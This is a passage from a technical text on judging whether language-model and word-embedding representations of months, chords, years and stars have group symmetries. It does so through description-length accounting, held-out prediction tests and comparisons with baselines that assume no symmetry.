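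**Group and labelling.** Specifying which of the five groups of order twelve was chosen after seeing the data takes log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. There are 12! ways to assign the months to the numbers 0 to 11. The starting month makes no difference, which removes a factor of 12. Steps of one, five, seven or eleven months all generate the same set of shifts, which removes a factor of 4. This leaves 11!/4 = 9,979,200 labellings, so specifying one chosen after seeing the data takes 23.3 bits. The calendar order needs no bits if the researcher fixes it beforehand, because the receiver already knows it.

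Specifying that the largest circle follows a particular order takes one more bit, 24.3 in total, because invariance alone cannot distinguish calendar order from the order January, June, November, April and so on, which advances five months at a time. For the 24 triads, a labelling by transpositions and inversions chosen afterwards would take 68.9 bits.

**Free entries.** The sender has to round each average before stating it. Let W be the range in which it may lie, q the rounding step, σ the noise in one entry and n the number of entries that share the average. Stating the average takes log₂(W/q) bits. Rounding it makes the n entries harder to predict, at an average cost of (nq²/24σ²) log₂ e bits. The total is smallest when

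q = σ√(12/n).

The best step for an average over twelve entries is therefore σ, and any further digits would add more bits than they save. If W is six standard deviations of the entries in the table, the seven averages take 32.9 bits, including the loss from rounding.

Once the averages are known, the residual spread of each entry is √0.13, or 0.36, of its original spread. Each entry therefore takes log₂(1/0.36), or about 1.47, fewer bits to state, which saves 114.8 bits over 78 entries.

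| Item, in bits | No structure | Cyclic, fixed beforehand | Cyclic, chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Labelling | 0 | 0 | 23.3 |
| Free entries | 4.7 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| Residuals, relative to no structure | 0 | −114.8 | −114.8 |
| Total | 4.7 | −81.9 | −56.3 |

The cyclic structure leads by about 87 bits if the researcher fixed it beforehand and by 61 if not. If the data really came from the distribution P behind the code for no structure, the probability that a given rival code would be shorter by at least b bits is at most 2^(−b). This is because any data x for which the rival's length L(x) is at least b bits shorter than −log₂ P(x) has probability P(x) of at most 2^(−b) · 2^(−L(x)), and the terms 2^(−L(x)) sum to at most one in any code that a receiver can decode unambiguously. The 23.3 bits for the labelling therefore have the same effect as multiplying a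 p-value by 9,979,200 to allow for that many attempts.

The leads were calculated as if the entries were independent. They are not, because they all come from the same text and each month's frequency is used in twelve of them. If the table held only as much information as 39 independent entries, the lead would shrink to 32 bits for a structure fixed beforehand and to 7 bits for one chosen afterwards. The evidence would then be strong or weak depending on whether the bits needed to specify the labelling are counted.

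A researcher who can't show when the labelling was chosen can compromise by reserving a one-bit codeword for the calendar order and using 24.3 bits for any other labelling. This keeps the description short for the obvious labelling while still allowing for an unexpected one.

### Partial maps and groupoids

If the year doesn't wrap around from December to January, partial shifts replace the cyclic group. Reversing the order is then the only relabelling that leaves the hypothesis unchanged, so there are 12!/2 labellings, and one chosen afterwards takes 27.8 bits to specify. The table has twelve free entries instead of seven, which adds about 17 bits at the same noise level. With the calendar order fixed, the partial shifts would have to explain about 91% of the variance to give a shorter description than the cyclic group, which explains 87%.

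The domains of these shifts take almost no bits to describe, because every move follows the same rule of applying wherever its result is still on the list. There are about 53 billion partial one-to-one maps on twelve concepts, so specifying one without a rule takes 35.6 bits. Each equation the map imposes removes one free entry, which saves less than 5 bits here, so the map would have to impose at least eight equations to shorten the total description.

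At this precision, stating that a single pair of inner products is equal never shortens the description. There are 66 inner products between different month vectors, and 2,145 ways to pick two of them. Stating that a particular two are equal takes 11.1 bits and saves less than 5. This is the right result, because many of the 2,145 pairs will agree by chance when the noise is large.

The same accounting disposes of the groupoid that fits any twelve vectors of equal length, with one arrow from each month to each month. Suppose the vectors have d coordinates. A plain list states their common length once and then d − 1 numbers for the direction of each vector, for a total of

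1 + 12(d − 1) = 12d − 11.

With the groupoid, the sender states January's vector (d numbers) and then eleven arrows from January to the other months. Each arrow must specify at least where January's vector goes, which takes d − 1 numbers. The total is

d + 11(d − 1) = 12d − 11.

The remaining 133 arrows follow by composition and inversion, so they require no extra bits, but they also add no predictions. In four dimensions, both descriptions need 37 numbers, and the groupoid description needs extra bits to specify that the structure is a groupoid. If the sender states each rotation in full, the description is even longer.

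A cyclic group with the once-a-year and twice-a-year waves needs eight numbers in the same four dimensions. Two set the sizes of the circles, and six set the orientation of the whole figure. This saves 29 numbers because repeating one rotation produces all twelve months.

Like the groupoid, the exact group actions on independent random vectors save no bits. To specify the matrix that moves every month one place, the sender has to give the image of each of the twelve vectors, and these images are the same twelve vectors. A semigroup generated by an arbitrary matrix also saves no bits, though it would if a few numbers were enough to specify the matrix.

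None of the works named here computes a description length for a groupoid account of language-model features, though such a calculation may exist elsewhere. *Compositional Symmetry as Compression* (2025) uses similar mathematics. It describes compression with Lie pseudogroups, which are families of smooth reversible maps that may each apply to only part of a space. But its theory is about agents that track a stream of sensory input, and it does not compute the description length of a structure fitted to a set of words.

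### When an exception is explained

To exempt k of n concepts from a symmetry, the sender names them, which takes log₂ (n choose k) bits, and then encodes their entries without using the symmetry. For the months, each of these entries takes 1.47 bits more than it would with the symmetry.

| Exempted months | Naming them | Entries without symmetry | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 bits | 12 | 21.2 bits |
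| 2 | 6.0 bits | 23 | 39.9 bits |
| 3 | 7.8 bits | 33 | 56.3 bits |

The description must also include the number of exemptions, which takes 2 bits if at most three are allowed. Naming the exempt months accounts for the smaller part of the added length. Three exemptions would remove almost all of the advantage of a cyclic structure chosen afterwards.

A researcher can excuse an exception by listing it and counting the extra bits, but explaining it requires a variable, measured without looking at the geometry, that predicts which concepts will depart from the symmetry and by how much. The sender can then replace the list with a rule, which takes few bits to describe if it has few adjustable parts.

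**The case of "May".** The word's two meanings lead to a definite prediction. Let s be the share of its occurrences that refer to the month. For any other word, the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence with "may" is exactly

s · r(month) + (1 − s) · r(verb),

where r(month) and r(verb) are the ratios for the two senses taken separately. In the Wikipedia extract of Storan and colleagues, the filtered counts put s at 16.4%. If the verb occurs near month names as often as chance predicts, r(verb) is 1. With the unfiltered "may", an entry that should be 1 (three times chance) then falls to 0.28. One measured number thus predicts a change in all eleven of May's entries with other months.

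Storan and colleagues instead filtered out the verb, which raised the mean cosine from 0.90 to 0.96. A single month could account for the whole difference if its cosine was about 0.24 before filtering and the other eleven were already at 0.96.

The word "may" has a much higher raw count than any other month name, which is reason enough to suspect it without looking at the circle. "March" and "august" also have other meanings, but their counts are in line with the rest, so a frequency check would not flag them.

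However, the filter is not fully independent of the statistic under test. One of its three conditions keeps "may" when the word next to it is another month. The co-occurrence counts give neighbouring words a weight of 16 and words sixteen places apart a weight of 1, so this condition keeps the cases that contribute most to May's co-occurrence with other months. A researcher could drop it and keep the two conditions about digits, or use a program that labels parts of speech. If the researcher chose among the three conditions after seeing the result, there were seven possible combinations, so the choice adds 2.8 bits to the description length, still far fewer than the 21 bits for exempting May outright.

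As a separate check, Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the bare names of the months and found that May was out of place in every layer. When they put the names in the sentence "The month of the year is", which rules out the verb, the distortion faded over successive layers. The double meaning therefore predicts both where the exception occurs and how to remove it. Their word embeddings cannot use context, so they left May out when computing the principal components. In the code, leaving May out is an exemption, but the same evidence justifies it.

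The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of Wikipedia articles about the wars. This explanation is plausible, but they give it in a note on the figure and don't compare the size of the kinks with any count of articles.

The number of bits needed to specify these exceptions depends heavily on how the researcher describes them. The two wars cover twelve of the 321 years from 1700 to 2020. Specifying twelve arbitrary years takes 70.8 bits, specifying two unbroken runs of years takes 28.7, and picking two wars from a list of twenty drawn up beforehand would take 7.6. These figures exclude the bits needed to specify how far each year is displaced, which only a quantitative rule can reduce.

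Such a rule cannot rest on the number of articles alone, because the table M already corrects for how often each year occurs. A kink requires the war years to be tied unusually closely to one another. If the explanation is right, 1939 and 1945 should co-occur more, relative to chance, than other pairs of years six years apart, and the same should hold within other wars that Wikipedia covers heavily. A researcher could also retrain the embeddings without the articles about the wars. If the kinks remained, the explanation would be wrong. Until someone runs such a test, the kinks are only an exception to the rule, without the kind of explanation available for the displacement of May.

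### Dependence on the language and on the noise

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. By a standard theorem, the shortest descriptions of the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant that does not depend on the data, because a program in one language can run in the other through a translator. This constant hardly matters with millions of data points, but with twelve concepts it can exceed the difference in description length between two structures.

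Liang and colleagues show that, for the restricted languages researchers can compute with, the choice of language can decide the result. In one of their examples, the language encodes every probability distribution as a complete table of the same length. No model is then simpler than any other, so the shortest description is the one that fits best. In another, the permitted symmetries are part of the language that sender and receiver share, so they take up no bits. A researcher could abuse this by designing a language around the structure that happened to fit.

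Even seemingly harmless coding conventions can change description lengths. Liang and colleagues mark the end of the model part with a scheme that roughly doubles that part's length, which would increase the length of a labelling from 23 bits to more than 46. In the code for the months, doubling the assumed range W adds one bit per free entry and so cuts the cyclic group's lead by 6 bits.

The best reply is to fix the language along with the group and the labelling before computing any lengths. The researcher can then repeat the calculation under a few other reasonable conventions. A lead of 87 bits survives any one of the changes just described, but a lead of 7 bits does not.

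Some of the arbitrariness also disappears if the sender averages over models instead of naming one. Liang and colleagues recount an argument from Grünwald's textbook. If a two-part code gives model θ the prior weight w(θ), its length is the smallest value of −log₂ w(θ) − log₂ P(data given θ). A Bayes code uses the marginal likelihood instead, and its length is

−log₂ Σ w(θ) P(data given θ).

The sum is at least as large as its largest term, so the Bayes code is never longer than the two-part code. Grünwald calls the two-part approach crude minimum description length and the Bayesian approach refined. For the months, averaging over all labellings adds at most 23.3 bits compared with knowing the best one beforehand, and fewer if several fit well. After whitening, every labelling fits equally well, so the labelling adds no bits, but the data also give no reason to prefer the calendar order.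 The weights w(θ) must still be chosen, so averaging doesn't entirely remove the dependence on the description language.

Whether May counts as an exception also depends on the noise. Suppose each of May's twelve entries is off by the current noise level, σ. Keeping May under the symmetry then takes about 9 extra bits to encode the residuals, and exempting it takes 21, so the shorter description keeps May in. If a larger corpus halved the noise, the same error would take about 35 bits and the exemption 33, so the shorter description would exempt May even though the language had not changed.

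Liang and colleagues observed this effect in a simulation with ten environments, which could be ten countries with different data. Each environment used one of 18 candidate mechanisms, and some shared one. Their code lists the k mechanisms in use, then assigns one to each environment. By their formula, this part of the description takes 18 bits for two mechanisms, 33 for four and 43 for seven. Naming a mechanism separately for every environment would take 42 bits. When seven mechanisms had generated the data, the shortest description used more of them as samples per environment increased. With few samples, treating similar mechanisms as identical gave a shorter description.

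The researcher should therefore report the code length together with the number of observations, an independent estimate of the noise, and the smallest departure that the code would have detected.

### Soft symmetries through compression

Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2026), in *An Informational Parsimony Perspective on Probabilistic Symmetries*, use information theory differently, to define relaxed symmetries directly. They start from the idea that a symmetry allows some distinctions to be dropped without loss, and ask which transformations are undetectable after a system has been compressed as far as possible. Their theorems also appear in an earlier version, *An Informational Parsimony Perspective on Symmetry-Based Structure Extraction* (2024).

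Their method generalises the information bottleneck, which compresses one variable while preserving what it reveals about another. To apply it to the months, let x be a month in the text and y a month that occurs near it, with p(y|x) the probability of y given x. A pair of permutations, σ for x and τ for y, is an equivariance if

p(τ(y)|σ(x)) = p(y|x) for all x and y.

Shifting both months by the same amount satisfies this condition if p(y|x) depends only on the gap between them. The condition is stricter than invariance of M, because p(y|x) also varies with how common month y is.

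An encoder κ then replaces each pair (x, y) with a code t. The method chooses an encoder that retains the least information about the pair while preserving a required amount λ of structure. Structure means the divergence between the actual distribution and one with the same frequencies for x but with y uniformly random. At the largest possible λ, the best encoder merges two pairs exactly when they have the same p(y|x). If p(y|x) depends only on the gap between the months, the 144 ordered pairs of months need at most seven codes.

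Charvin and colleagues prove that, at this setting, a pair of permutations is an equivariance exactly when applying it never changes the code. The theorem covers finite sets in which every pair has a positive probability. They obtain a soft equivariance by lowering λ and keeping the same test. The encoder then merges pairs whose probabilities differ, so more transformations pass, and every exact equivariance still passes at every lower λ. The transformations may also be random or irreversible, so they can include moves that merge concepts, as a semigroup can.

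A predecessor, *Towards Information Theory-Based Discovery of Equivariances* (2023), measured softness by the mutual information between input and output that the compression keeps, and it needed an additional technical assumption to characterise exact equivariances. The newer work's experiments used simple synthetic systems with several nested symmetries, each disturbed to a different degree. As the compression increased, the experiments recovered the disturbed symmetries one after another, each at a value of the trade-off where the best encoder changed abruptly. A researcher could use such values to find where a tolerance would matter, but the experiments did not use language data.

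This approach still allows trivial fits. At λ = 0 the encoder can give every pair the same code, and then every transformation passes. Even at the largest λ, two pairs can share a code because their probabilities happen to be equal, though no equivariance maps one pair to the other. Charvin and colleagues prove that the codes do not, in general, coincide with the orbits of the equivariance group.

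The quantity they minimise is also an incomplete description length, because it counts the information that the code retains about a pair when the distribution is already known but omits the bits needed to describe the encoder or the transformation. A researcher who searched for a soft cyclic symmetry of the months in this way would still have to add 23.3 bits for a labelling chosen afterwards, plus the bits needed to specify λ.

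## Predicting geometry that was not used in the fit

Penalties and code lengths use one set of data to estimate how well a model would predict another. A researcher can also measure this directly by leaving some data out of the fit and comparing the model's predictions with them. Flexibility that only helped the model fit noise will not improve these predictions and may worsen them. But the test is hard only if the held-out data differ from the fitted data in a way that is relevant to the symmetry.

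### What can be held out

*Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a paper about models of brain activity, distinguishes several levels of generalisation. At the lowest level, results generalise to new measurements of the same subjects under the same conditions. At higher levels, they generalise to new subjects, new conditions, or both. For neural networks, new measurements are more documents or prompts, a new subject is another trained network, and a new condition is another concept. A symmetry also makes predictions about components and pairs of concepts that the researcher has not yet examined.

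| Held out | Example | What can make a good score too easy |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Half of the Bach chorales | Any regularity recurs in the other half, symmetric or not |
| Pairs of concepts | Co-occurrences between months | Other words carry the same information |
| Concepts | July to December | Near neighbours, if only single months are missing |
| Higher harmonics | Later components of the star activations | Smooth dependence on position |
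| Whole networks | A second language model | Shared training text |

Karkada and colleagues erased all co-occurrences between months, which makes their experiment a test on held-out pairs. The Gram matrix of the resulting embeddings came close to the erased table. In a smaller version, the twelve months and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, while the months and the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. This is good evidence that the season influences many words. But the reconstruction doesn't use a group, so its success supports a hidden seasonal variable more directly than cyclic symmetry.

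A test on a new network is also weaker when the prediction uses numbers estimated from that network. Storan and colleagues tested ChordBERT, the small network trained on chord sequences, and report a mean cosine of 0.91 between predicted and actual chord positions, compared with 0.29 for shuffled chords. But they estimated the numbers in the prediction from ChordBERT's own Gram matrix, and carried over only the group and the labelling from Bach's music. A stricter test would have carried over the numbers too.

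### Counting the equations that remain

Before running a test, a researcher can count how many ways the symmetry could fail it. Suppose the claim is that one matrix T maps each month's vector to the next month's. In four dimensions, T has 16 entries. The twelve transitions between months have four coordinates each, which gives 48 equations. Fitting T uses up 16 of them, leaving 32 that can test the claim.

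Centring reduces this number. If the twelve vectors sum to zero, adding up all the transitions gives 0 = T · 0, which holds for any matrix T. Four of the equations therefore hold automatically, and 28 remain. The four transitions from January to May determine T, and the 28 equations correspond to its predictions of four coordinates for each of the seven months from June to December.

This version leaks a little information, because the average that the researcher subtracted includes the months that T is supposed to predict. The researcher can avoid the leak by leaving the vectors uncentred and fitting a constant vector as part of the map, which adds four parameters. January to June then determine the map, which again predicts 28 coordinates, covering July to December and the return to January. The principal components should also come from the training months alone.

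In r dimensions, centred months leave r(11 − r) equations:

| Dimensions | Free coordinates of the months | Entries of T | Equations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 4 | 18 |
| 4 | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| 6 | 66 | 36 | 30 |
| 8 | 88 | 64 | 24 |
| 10 | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| 11 | 121 | 121 | 0 |

The twelve month vectors usually span eleven dimensions after centring. When they do, some matrix maps each month exactly to the next, whatever the vectors are. *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2013), which studies how to extract a linear map from a series of measurements, notes that such an exact fit is possible even when a nonlinear process produced the data.

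Karkada and colleagues reached this limit in an experiment with the years 1900 to 2020. They trained a linear map to recover the year from its embedding, using 60 of the years, and tested it on 60 others. When they kept as many dimensions as there were training years, the training error vanished and the test error peaked.

A group restricts T much more than this count reflects. If T must be a rotation that returns to the start after twelve steps, eight numbers determine all twelve positions in four dimensions, which leaves 36 equations. Rotations also extrapolate better because they never change lengths. If noise makes an unconstrained fitted matrix stretch vectors by 5% at each step, the error in length reaches 41% after seven steps.

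### Neighbours, gaps and unseen moves

A test is easier than its number of equations suggests if the held-out points lie between known neighbours. For example, if March is held out, we can predict its position by averaging those of February and April. On the once-a-year circle, the prediction lies in exactly the right direction from the centre, at 87% of the right distance, so its cosine with the true position is 1. The calculation uses only the fact that March comes between February and April, not a group.

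Leaving out July to December is much harder. The midpoint of the straight line from June to January lies in the direction between March and April, on the opposite side of the circle from the missing months. A rotation by 30 degrees per month, estimated from January to June, still puts all six in the right place. (A smooth curve that the researcher requires to close could also do well, which calls for a separate comparison.)

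Random splits nearly always test interpolation. In the experiment with years, about three quarters of the test years had an adjacent year in the training set. To avoid this, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, held out whole countries, states and decades when they recovered places and dates from activations. They worried that a network might represent only which country a city belongs to, while the fitted map learned the positions of the countries from the training labels. Accuracy fell with these groups held out, especially for places, but stayed clearly better than random.

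*World Properties without World Models* (2026) divides about 36,600 historical figures into five consecutive periods by year of death, and holds out each period in turn. Predicting the earliest period (935 BC to 1150) or the latest (1815 to 2021) requires extrapolation, while the middle three have training data on both sides. The paper warns against computing R² within a single held-out period, because R² compares the error with the spread of the true values, which is small within a period. It instead computes R² from the pooled predictions for all five periods, and reports the median error for each.

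A researcher can also use a group to predict the effects of moves they never fitted. For the chords, the matrices for transposition by a semitone and for one inversion determine the matrices for all 24 group elements, since every element can be made by repeating and combining these two moves. A researcher could fit the two matrices on some chords and check their products on others.

The major and minor triads allow an even stricter test. In the leading plane of the Bach embeddings, transposing by one semitone should turn every chord by 150 degrees. A researcher could measure this rotation on the twelve major chords, take the position of C minor from the data, and predict the other eleven minor chords by repeating the rotation. Under the PLR group, which moves minor chords down when it moves major chords up, the minor chords should turn the other way. Of the eleven predicted positions, only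 that of F sharp minor is the same for both groups. A smooth curve through the major chords makes no prediction for the minor ones.

### One half of Bach's chorales against the other

For their main held-out test, Storan and colleagues split the documents, 371 chorales, at random into two halves and fitted eight hypotheses on one half. Seven were the symmetries compared earlier by AIC and BIC, and the eighth was the unconstrained table, with all 300 entries free. They used the six leading eigenvectors of each fitted table to predict the positions of the 24 chords in three planes. They then computed the same three planes from the raw table of the other half, rotated or reflected each predicted plane to match, and took the mean cosine between predicted and actual positions. They did this for ten random splits.

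When fitted to a full half of the documents, the unconstrained table predicted the other half best, by a small margin. The table constrained only by transposition did almost as well, as did the one constrained by transposition and inversion, which has only 19 free entries. The unconstrained table has no symmetry and scored highest because Bach's habits in one half recur in the other, so a high score on held-out documents is not by itself evidence of symmetry.

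The hypotheses differ more when there is less music to learn from. Storan and colleagues fixed one half as the test set and trained on subsets of the other, averaging over 15 random draws at each size. With 12 chorales, transposition with inversion reached a mean cosine of 0.892, the highest of the eight hypotheses. The unconstrained table needed about 50 chorales to match it.

A rough count explains the difference. Twelve chorales contain about 790 chords. They give roughly 1,400 pairs of major or minor triads at most three places apart, or about five pairs for each of the 300 entries. The symmetry pools these entries into 19 classes, with about 75 pairs in each.

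As with the geometric AIC, pooling can improve prediction even if the symmetry is false. Averaging a class of 16 entries, about the average size here, starts to harm prediction only when the true differences between the entries are almost as large as the noise. More music reduces the noise but not these differences, so pooling by an approximate symmetry predicts better at first and worse eventually, while pooling by an exact one never does worse on average. The amount of data at which pooling starts to predict worse than not pooling can be used to estimate how far the symmetry is from exact.

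The chorales fit the pattern of an approximate symmetry, but the evidence against an exact one is weak. The unconstrained table's lead is small, and the ten splits all reuse the same chorales. Storan and colleagues also added half a count to every pair of chords when they built the tables, which raises the entries for rare chords in both halves. The unconstrained table can fit this distortion, whereas averaging removes much of it, so the distortion may account for part of the lead.

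Two random halves of the data also resemble each other more than either would resemble new music. Bach harmonised some hymn tunes several times, so two settings of the same tune can end up in different halves. Keeping all settings of a tune in the same half would make the test stricter, and testing on another composer would make it stricter still.

The experiment gives good evidence that transposition and inversion are a useful constraint when learning from little data. It doesn't establish that Bach treated major and minor chords alike. Even with all the chorales, the predictions become less accurate in later planes, with mean cosines of 0.98, 0.94 and 0.80 in the first three.

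### Curves with a single free width

Karkada and colleagues estimate σ, the width of the exponential decay in co-occurrence, from the word counts. Their formulas then give the entire curve without further fitting to the embeddings.

For the months, σ determines only the relative sizes of the waves, but for the years it also determines their frequencies. If the list of years runs from x = −1 to x = 1, the odd-numbered components are waves sin(kx), where k satisfies

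k = (n + 1)π/2 − arctan(σk) for n = 1, 3, 5 and so on.

With σ = 0.5, the slowest wave has k = 2.29 and completes 73% of a cycle between the first year and the last. For any σ, this wave must complete between half a cycle and a whole one. Plotting any two components against each other should produce a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by a point whose horizontal and vertical positions each follow a sine wave.

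The published plots agree well with these predictions for both Wikipedia embeddings and Gemma 2 2B. Karkada and colleagues also tested new concepts by treating each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, and the 365 dates follow the predicted curves too.

The predictions leave some features of the data unexplained:

- The formulas usually miss the overall size of the curve. Karkada and colleagues fit σ to M, but the embeddings they study treat the negative eigenvalues of M as positive.
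- The exponential doesn't fit the entries for a month with itself. This error adds roughly the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it preserves the order of the waves but changes their relative sizes.
- For the years, they have to shift the table by a constant before fitting. Centring should remove the effect of that shift.

The step from counts to word embeddings is also mostly algebra, so the curves in Gemma 2 2B are the harder test. Even there, the prediction relies on both a symmetry and an assumption of smooth decay.

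### The sphere of stars

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) began by searching for a sphere in the activations of seven language models. They used the names of 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They inserted each name into 25 unfinished sentences that don't mention coordinates, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the activations at the last token.

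At each layer, they kept the leading principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the objects' true positions on a unit sphere. To test the map, they left out one object at a time, fitted the map on the other 187, and predicted the missing position. With eight components, all but one of the models reached an R² of 65% to 85% at their best layers, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. Random guesses would have a median error of 90 degrees.

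Leaving out one object is a mild test, because it usually leaves close neighbours in the training set. If 188 objects were scattered at random over the sky, half of them would have another within about 7 degrees. The list also includes the constellation of every star on it. When Betelgeuse is left out, the training set still contains Orion, Rigel and the Orion Nebula.

The activations must follow the layout of the sky on a scale larger than single constellations, and not just encode which constellation each object belongs to. If the 88 constellations had unrelated positions in the space of the eight components, a linear map would explain only about a tenth of the variance in their true positions, even on its own training data. But an arrangement that follows the sky smoothly could pass this test without being symmetric under rotations. Leaving out a whole region, such as everything south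 of the celestial equator, would be a better test of symmetry.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich compared the sphere with a flat map, whose coordinates are the sky's equivalents of longitude and latitude. A flat map has to cut the sky along a line, so neighbours on either side of the cut are far apart on the map. They modelled the squared distances between activations as a weighted sum of contributions from the sphere's three coordinates and the map's two. The sky's longitude contributed nothing or had a negative weight, which rules out the flat map in the eight leading components. They also found no consistent relation between an object's distance from the centre of the sphere and its real distance from Earth.

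The sphere depends heavily on the prompt. Berdnikov and Liokumovich started with more varied sentences and kept the type that gave better results, sentences about an object's immediate surroundings in the night sky. With general sentences, such as "X is known for", the eight leading components contain almost no information about position. The claim therefore holds for activations in a particular context, and new prompts of the same type would test it only in that context.

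gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was the exception among the seven models. When asked directly for coordinates, it placed more than 70% of the objects within one degree of their true positions, about as well as the other models that reason before answering. A network can evidently give accurate sky coordinates without having this sphere in its leading components.

### Second- and third-degree harmonics

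Rotational symmetry predicts that five second-degree harmonics and then seven third-degree ones follow the sphere, and Storan and colleagues tested this. The second-degree harmonics are quadratic functions of position, such as xy and x² − y², that take the same value at opposite points in the sky. Two objects at opposite points should therefore coincide in these five directions.

In Mistral Large 2, the mean cosine between the predicted second-degree coordinates and principal components 5 to 12 was 0.73, compared with 0.17 for shuffled objects. The table gives the results for all seven models, each at the layer from which a linear map best recovers the positions.

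| Model | Variance of Gram matrix explained by angle | Degrees of successive components |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 58% | First, then second |
| Mistral Large 2 | 49% | First, then second, then third |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 48% | First, then second |
| Qwen3-32B | 44% | First, then second with one first-degree component among them, then third |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | First, then second with one first-degree component among them, then third |
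| Mixtral-8x22B | 24% | First, then second with one first-degree component among them, then fourth |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7% | No clear order |

Storan and colleagues count the first five models as showing the harmonic order and call Mixtral borderline. The evidence is much better for the second degree than for the third, which appears in only three of the five models. This is partly because the published data contain only 16 components per layer. A complete set of harmonics up to the third degree would take up 15 of them, and another component mostly separates stars from constellations.

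For Mistral Large 2, Storan and colleagues searched within components 5 to 12 for the five-dimensional subspace that best matched the prediction. They repeated this search for every shuffle, so the value of 0.17 already allows for it. However, they chose the range of components after seeing where second-degree harmonics appeared, and they did not repeat that choice for the shuffles. The effect should be small, because even a search through all 16 components would raise the score for shuffled objects only to about 0.24, by a rough calculation.

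A more serious limitation is that shuffled objects are a weak baseline, as they were for the months. When similarity falls off smoothly with distance, quadratic coordinates often follow linear ones even without a symmetry group. Exact rotational symmetry also requires the five second-degree coordinates to have equal variance. Comparing their variances would test this, but the cosine of 0.73 does not, because the method for finding the best subspace ignores the size of each component.

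### Choosing four books out of 24

Storan and colleagues then looked for the same harmonics in ordinary text. They started with 24 old astronomy books and kept those in which the co-occurrence of two objects correlated with the cosine of the angle between them in the sky (p < 0.05). Four books passed, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.45. Together, these books have about 131,000 tokens and mention 39 objects often enough to analyse.

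| Harmonics in the four books | Mean cosine with prediction | Shuffled objects, mean | Exceeded by 5% of shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Second degree | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The first-degree result is close to circular. The cosine of the angle between two objects is the inner product of their positions on the unit sphere, and first-degree harmonics produce exactly this table of inner products. Selecting books by their correlation with the table therefore means selecting books that contain first-degree harmonics. The shuffles don't correct for this because they reuse the four chosen books instead of repeating the selection.

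About one of the 24 books would pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance, but four did, all with p-values of about 0.01 or less. So some books do follow the layout of the sky, though the effect in the four selected books is probably exaggerated.

Second-degree harmonics are a fairer test because they are uncorrelated with the selection criterion for objects spread evenly over the sky. The result for these harmonics is only slightly above the 95th percentile of the shuffled results.

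To check whether a small corpus could explain the weaker structure, Storan and colleagues simulated books whose statistics depend exactly on angle. Simulated corpora of the same size had first-degree cosines mostly between 0.27 and 0.56, and corpora 32 to 64 times as large reached the language model's 0.92, so a shortage of text is a possible explanation. But the researchers took the strength of the dependence on angle from the same four books, so any exaggeration from the selection carries over to the simulation. A Wikipedia extract of 17 million tokens did not make up for the shortage. Its co-occurrence had a correlation of only 0.01 with the cosine, partly because many star names have other meanings.

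Holding out part of the books would remove the circularity. A researcher could select books using half of the objects and look for harmonics among the other half, or select books using odd-numbered chapters and test on even-numbered ones.

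## Comparison with models that contain no symmetry

A model can predict unseen concepts well without assuming a group. A smooth closed curve would also put July to December in plausible positions, and a test against shuffled labels cannot rule out such a curve. The researcher therefore needs to fit a baseline that assumes no group action to the same vectors. The choice of baseline matters because almost any curved model beats a straight line, whereas beating a closed curve with no imposed symmetry would be evidence for the symmetry itself.

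### Closed curves and cyclic symmetries

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain loops and curves without a symmetry group. They describe a concept as a set of values with distances between them. For dates of the year, the distance is the number of days between two dates, counted the shorter way around the year. They assume that a continuous one-to-one map takes the values to vectors. The vectors therefore have the same topology as the concept, so dates form a loop and years form an open curve.

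Topology ignores lengths and angles. Every closed curve that doesn't cross itself is topologically a circle, however stretched or lopsided. A cyclic symmetry also requires equal spacing, and it requires the Gram matrix to have equal entries at equal lags. Two artificial examples show the difference:

- **An ellipse.** Put month m at (2 cos 30m°, sin 30m°), on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. The months still form a loop in calendar order, but the cyclic averages explain only 74% of the variance in the Gram matrix.
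- **An uneven circle.** Put month m on a perfect circle at the angle 30m° + 28.6° · sin 30m°. The gaps between neighbours now range from 16 to 44 degrees, yet after centring the cyclic averages still explain 88% of the variance.

The second figure is close to the 87% that Storan and colleagues report for the months' co-occurrence table. A score that high can therefore come from a clearly uneven loop, so the researcher also has to check whether the unexplained part looks like noise or follows a pattern around the year.

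Modell and colleagues also assume that the cosine similarity of two nearby values depends only on the distance between them, and they prove that lengths along the curve are then proportional to lengths in the concept. This assumption is a local form of the symmetry, because it makes the Gram entries of unit vectors equal at equal small lags. If it held at all distances, the whole Gram matrix would be invariant. Only their first assumption, continuity, gives a baseline without symmetry.

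They also observe that real loops are distorted. The months and weekdays in Mistral 7B, a small open language model, look circular in two dimensions but rise and fall in the third. A cyclic group also predicts such a bend, from the twice-a-year wave. Since a bent loop fits both accounts, the test has to compare entries at equal lags.

### Baselines from polynomials to neighbour graphs

**Polynomials.** The simplest curved baseline models each coordinate of the vectors as a low-degree polynomial in the label. A cubic can turn at most twice, so it cannot follow a pattern that repeats many times. Assuming Gaussian noise gives the model a likelihood, and averaging that likelihood over the prior on the coefficients gives the model's evidence.

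Even a polynomial curve has a symmetry in a weak sense. Adding one to v sends (1, v, v², v³) to (1, v + 1, (v + 1)², (v + 1)³), and each new entry is a weighted sum of the old ones, so the same matrix maps the point for any v to the point for v + 1. The cubic lacks a symmetry only if symmetries must preserve distances.

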